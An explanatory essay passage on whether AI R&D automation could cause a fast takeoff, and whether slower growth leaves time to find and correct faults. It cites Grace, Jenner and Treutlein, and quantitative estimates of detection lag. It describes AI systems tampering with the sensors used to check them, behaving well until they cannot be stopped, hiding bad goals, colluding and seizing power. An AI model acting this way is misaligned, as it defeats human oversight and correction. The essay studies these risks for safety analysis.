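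In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tried to estimate the balance from past software progress. They ask what would happen if AI did all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Their measure, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. It equals *a* divided by *b*, so growth accelerates if *r* is above 1.

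Researchers estimate *r* by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Epoch AI's researchers had already done this for several kinds of software, including computer vision and a chess engine, and got values on both sides of 1 with wide margins of error. In an August 2025 follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a middle estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With *b* at 1, an *r* of 1.2 gives the 0.2 in the table. They gave about a 60% chance that such a loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

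These ranges are very wide, and the data can't settle even the sign. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power also grew together for years, so it's hard to say how much each contributed to better software. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this question in 2025 using data from leading AI companies. In one version of their analysis, researchers could substitute for missing computing power, which would allow a software explosion on existing chips. In another, which accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, researchers couldn't make up for the missing computing power.

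### What people have measured so far

Direct measurements of *k* would help most, but they are hard to get. In 2025 the evaluation group METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster, which shows why a laboratory's survey of its own staff is a poor way to measure a speed-up. The tools they used are long out of date, so the result isn't evidence that AI slows anyone down now.

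The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. This evidence is relevant because it concerns how fast AI can improve AI, not just whether it can. But the estimate covers only one company, and faster research leads to better models only as far as experiments and computing power allow.

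A large effect should eventually bend Epoch's capability trend upward. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, 5 points above the previous best, which is about four months of progress at the usual rate. Epoch judged that this beat the earlier trend, but one model is weak evidence. Suppose that half of all progress comes from research and half from more computing power. Doubling the speed of research would then raise the trend from 14 points a year to 21. After six months the difference would be 3.5 points, less than the gap between those two records, so a doubling could be under way without being detectable in the index.

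Grace predicted that, if she was right about speed, AI would reach roughly human level at various tasks and contribute to AI research. She expected this to help "to an extent familiar from other technological progress feedback" without producing a superintelligence in minutes. AI now contributes to its own development, and this has not produced a superintelligence in minutes. That is evidence against only the most extreme version of fast takeoff, and not yet against the view that the decisive acceleration will take months and begin once AI can replace the best researchers.

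The word "familiar" is harder to check because she gave no number. Moore's law suggests one reading. Better tools made chip designers more productive, but the problems got harder, and the rate of progress stayed roughly constant while the effort grew. Two years of progress at about 14 points a year fit that pattern quite well. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, progress should soon stop fitting it.

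## Whether slower growth would leave time for correction

If AI keeps improving at its present pace, it may be useful for years while still too weak to take over. Grace thinks such a period would probably prevent immediate death and make a slow power grab easier to control.

Grace claims that slower growth would reduce the risk, but not that it would eliminate it. In one of her scenarios, slightly superhuman AI systems have no legal rights, private fortunes or access to positions of power, and she says that even these systems might take power in the long run if nothing else changed.

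Grace also argues that if AI is only a little better than people with good tools, power will shift toward AI more slowly, giving people time to push back by subsidizing human involvement or putting AI systems at a disadvantage in the economy. Governments usually need months or years to pass and enforce such laws, so a takeoff lasting a few weeks would leave no time for them.

Byrnes doubts even the weaker claim that risk is lower under a slow takeoff, since he expects groups of AIs to form eventually in either case. Slow growth could also add dangers by giving more companies and governments time to see what AI is worth and join the race. And if AI gets slightly better every month, there is no obvious point at which to stop, because each step looks about as safe as the one before. Physicists who fear that a new machine will destroy the world, by contrast, know they have to settle the matter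 before they switch it on.

### Faults that time might not reveal

Five days after Grace posted her list to LessWrong, AI safety researchers Jenner and Treutlein (2022) published a long reply, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They put aside the question of whether slightly superhuman AI could defeat humanity, and argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some can defeat it.

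Their reason is that people want things that are very hard to achieve, such as an end to all disease. Competition makes some goals even harder. An AI that places political advertisements extremely well might win an election without being dangerous, but if the other party has one too, winning takes a better system. Eventually, someone will want a result that is harder to achieve than disempowering humanity, and will build a system that can do it. If that's right, a slow takeoff mainly changes when such a system is built, and Jenner and Treutlein say they are not concerned with the timing.

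The date does matter if people learn enough in the meantime. Engineers usually make things safe by trial and error, and Jenner and Treutlein agree that people mostly won't build AI they know will turn out badly. But they describe two ways this could go wrong, both taken from Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. People might fail to notice the bad results and drift into a world with almost nothing of value left. Or the methods that keep AI under control might work up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly, with no chance to try again.

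In one of their examples, an AI tampers with the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine. If people train the AI by rewarding results they approve of, they will also reward the tampering. Another ten years of the same training wouldn't help, because people would still see false readings.

Søren Elverlin, who runs a reading group on AI safety, objects that a strategic AI would behave well for as long as people could still stop it. If he is right, there would be no failed power grabs to practise on. This is a serious problem for Grace's scenario, in which people get plenty of practice at dealing with AI power grabs over several decades.

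His objection is convincing for an AI that judges its own chances accurately. But a slow takeoff would include many earlier AIs with worse judgment, and some of those with bad goals should try to take over too soon or lie clumsily and get caught. People would get no warning only if AI became good at hiding bad goals before any system with bad goals made a visible mistake. That could happen, since hiding bad goals is probably much easier than taking over the world.

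### What the reply's authors conceded

One commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's post thought they had answered the wrong claim. The commenter thought Grace gave good arguments that things will go fine if takeoff is slow, while Jenner and Treutlein attacked the idea that things will go fine if AI never becomes dangerously capable. One of the two answered that they hadn't read Grace that way and had found no arguments in her post that a slow takeoff would go fine. This author thought the main disagreement was about how much a slow takeoff would help, since deception and optimizing for whatever people measure would cause trouble at any speed. The commenter then agreed that Grace's post wasn't about the stronger claim, that a slow takeoff would go fine, but still found that claim more interesting to debate.

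The same commenter, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, got a concession from Grace on another point. He asked her whether each of her benign scenarios is secure in the long run, much as Jenner and Treutlein had asked whether humanity would ever reach a permanently secure state. By her own description, at least one of the scenarios isn't. In it, AI systems stay weak because everyone knows they want power for pointless ends, but they are very persuasive, and there is a constant risk that people will willingly hand them power.

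The commenter replied that humanity doesn't need perfect safety, because catastrophe never becomes certain if the yearly risk falls quickly enough. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year. If it stays there, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five. If it halves every ten years instead, humanity has about an 82% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. The author agreed and called this a weakness of their post. But the risk has to keep falling while AI becomes more capable, and slow growth doesn't guarantee that.

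Another commenter objected to treating the ability to take over as a fixed threshold. Some possible AI could take over the world as it was in 2022, but by the time anyone builds it, people will have learned more about controlling AI and may have other AI systems helping them. The commenter compared this to the history of weapons. Spain began its conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, and a modern force could probably do the same with far fewer. Yet no soldier today can conquer even a small city alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. A soldier who wants to seize power needs others to join in, and many coups fail because the plotters can't rely on each other.

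In *All of Erik Jenner's Comments + Replies*, Jenner accepted that "our response to part C", the part of Grace's list that includes quantity and speed, "doesn't address this well". He thought AIs would be pretty likely to collude at some point, in which case the comparison with soldiers fails. Copies of one model might not need to recruit each other if they share a goal.

Jenner also had worries that don't depend on collusion. He expected AI to improve much faster than people improve at dealing with it. Even law-abiding AIs might leave people owning the whole economy on paper while finding it harder and harder to get what they want. He also pointed out that if AIs would stay within human institutions only under a slow takeoff, this idea can't make anyone more confident of safety than they are of a slow takeoff. Someone who puts 30% on a fast takeoff can be at most 70% confident of safety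 on that basis.

In the same exchange with Jenner, Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, was fairly skeptical of a takeoff in under about six months. But he was quite worried that society adapts so slowly that even years of gradual progress, with clear warning signs, might not be enough.

### How much AI grows before anyone finds a fault

Gleave's worry depends on two speeds, and a simple calculation puts them together. If capability doubles every *D* months and people take *L* months to find a fault, then by the time they find it capability has multiplied by

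2^(*L* / *D*)

With a lag of two months, capability grows by about 12% if it doubles yearly and fourfold if it doubles monthly.

| Time to find the fault | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 3 months | Doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.03 times | 1.11 times | 1.38 times |
| 2 months | 1.12 times | 1.59 times | 4 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

An AI's error can realistically go unreported for two months. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026). The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a correction that doesn't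 require repairing the model.

A repair designed for one system will probably still work on a system that is 12% more capable, but it's much less likely to work on one that is four times as capable. This supports Grace's claim that slower growth is safer, at least for faults that people can find.

Suppose AI has to become about a thousand times more capable before it can take over, which is ten doublings. If its capability doubles every year, people have ten years to look for faults, enough for 60 searches of two months each. If it doubles every month, they have ten months, enough for five searches. If each search has a 5% chance of exposing a particular dangerous fault, the probability that people never find it is 5% with yearly doubling and 77% with monthly doubling. But if the AI hides the fault so well that each search has only a 0.1% chance of exposing it, those probabilities rise to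 94% and 99.5%.

The extra nine years would therefore help a great deal in finding ordinary faults, but barely at all with the kind Elverlin describes. Even the 5% figure is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that each search is independent, and people who repeat the same test tend to miss the same things.

If customers adopt AI cautiously, there might be more time to correct problems even if AI itself improves quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes would endanger people. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes both this and the idea that people needn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate. Slow adoption would limit the harm from a faulty AI in a hospital, but it wouldn't slow a feedback loop inside an AI company, which is the first to use its own AI.

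### Whether AI speeds up correction too

The table holds the lag fixed while growth gets faster, which may make fast growth look worse than it would be. AI that speeds up research could also speed up safety research. If capability doubled every month instead of every year, but people and their AI tools found faults twelve times faster, the two-month lag would shrink to five days. Capability would then grow by 12% before anyone noticed a fault, the same as with yearly doubling.

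Jenner and Treutlein raise a closely related question, whether trial and error will keep working until people can hand safety research over to AI, and identify it as a possible important point of disagreement. If trial and error lasts that long, correction might keep pace with growth from then on. They think it will quite likely break down before then.

AI should be most useful for fixing faults that people have identified and know how to measure, because it can try many fixes and score each one. Jenner and Treutlein worry about faults where the measurement itself is misleading, and an AI that tries to improve a misleading score could make the problem harder to see.

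In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett gives a reason to expect automated correction to keep up. Checking work is usually easier than producing it, so people should be able to tell whether an AI slightly smarter than them is behaving badly, and train it accordingly. That AI can then help them align a smarter one, and so on.

For this to run quickly, AI has to be good at judging safety work. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested one part of that skill in *TASTE* by having models choose the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. That is only slightly better than guessing, which would score 60% or better about one time in thirty on so few pairs. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored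 near chance and one scored below it, so general progress over those months doesn't seem to have improved this skill.

Researchers are developing methods to help people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check alone. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, finds that the basic versions have worked better than he expected, though researchers have put less effort into them than he had hoped. Jenner had said that his disagreement over AI helpers depended on whether such methods would work.

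As in AI research generally, any step that people must do themselves limits the speed-up. Suppose half of the two-month lag is experiments and half is human judgment. If AI makes the experiments twelve times faster, the lag falls only to about 33 days. With capability doubling every month, AI would still become more than twice as capable in that time.

### Slowing down on purpose

Governments and developers could also gain time for correction by slowing growth. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace argues that people worried about AI risk should consider pushing for this. She disputes the claim that it can't be done, saying that ethical and safety concerns have already halted or sharply curtailed many technologies, including human gene editing and nuclear energy.

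Lengthening the doubling time from three months to twelve would cut growth during a two-month lag from 59% to 12%. But the competition that Jenner and Treutlein describe makes slowing down hard. If one developer slows down alone, its rivals could overtake it, and the most capable systems would then come from companies that hadn't slowed.

The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. In the example of the ten doublings, five searches that each have a 45% chance of finding the dangerous fault are about as likely to find it as sixty searches with a 5% chance each. A short delay spent inventing better tests could therefore do more good than years of repeating the old ones, especially if an AI is hiding the fault.
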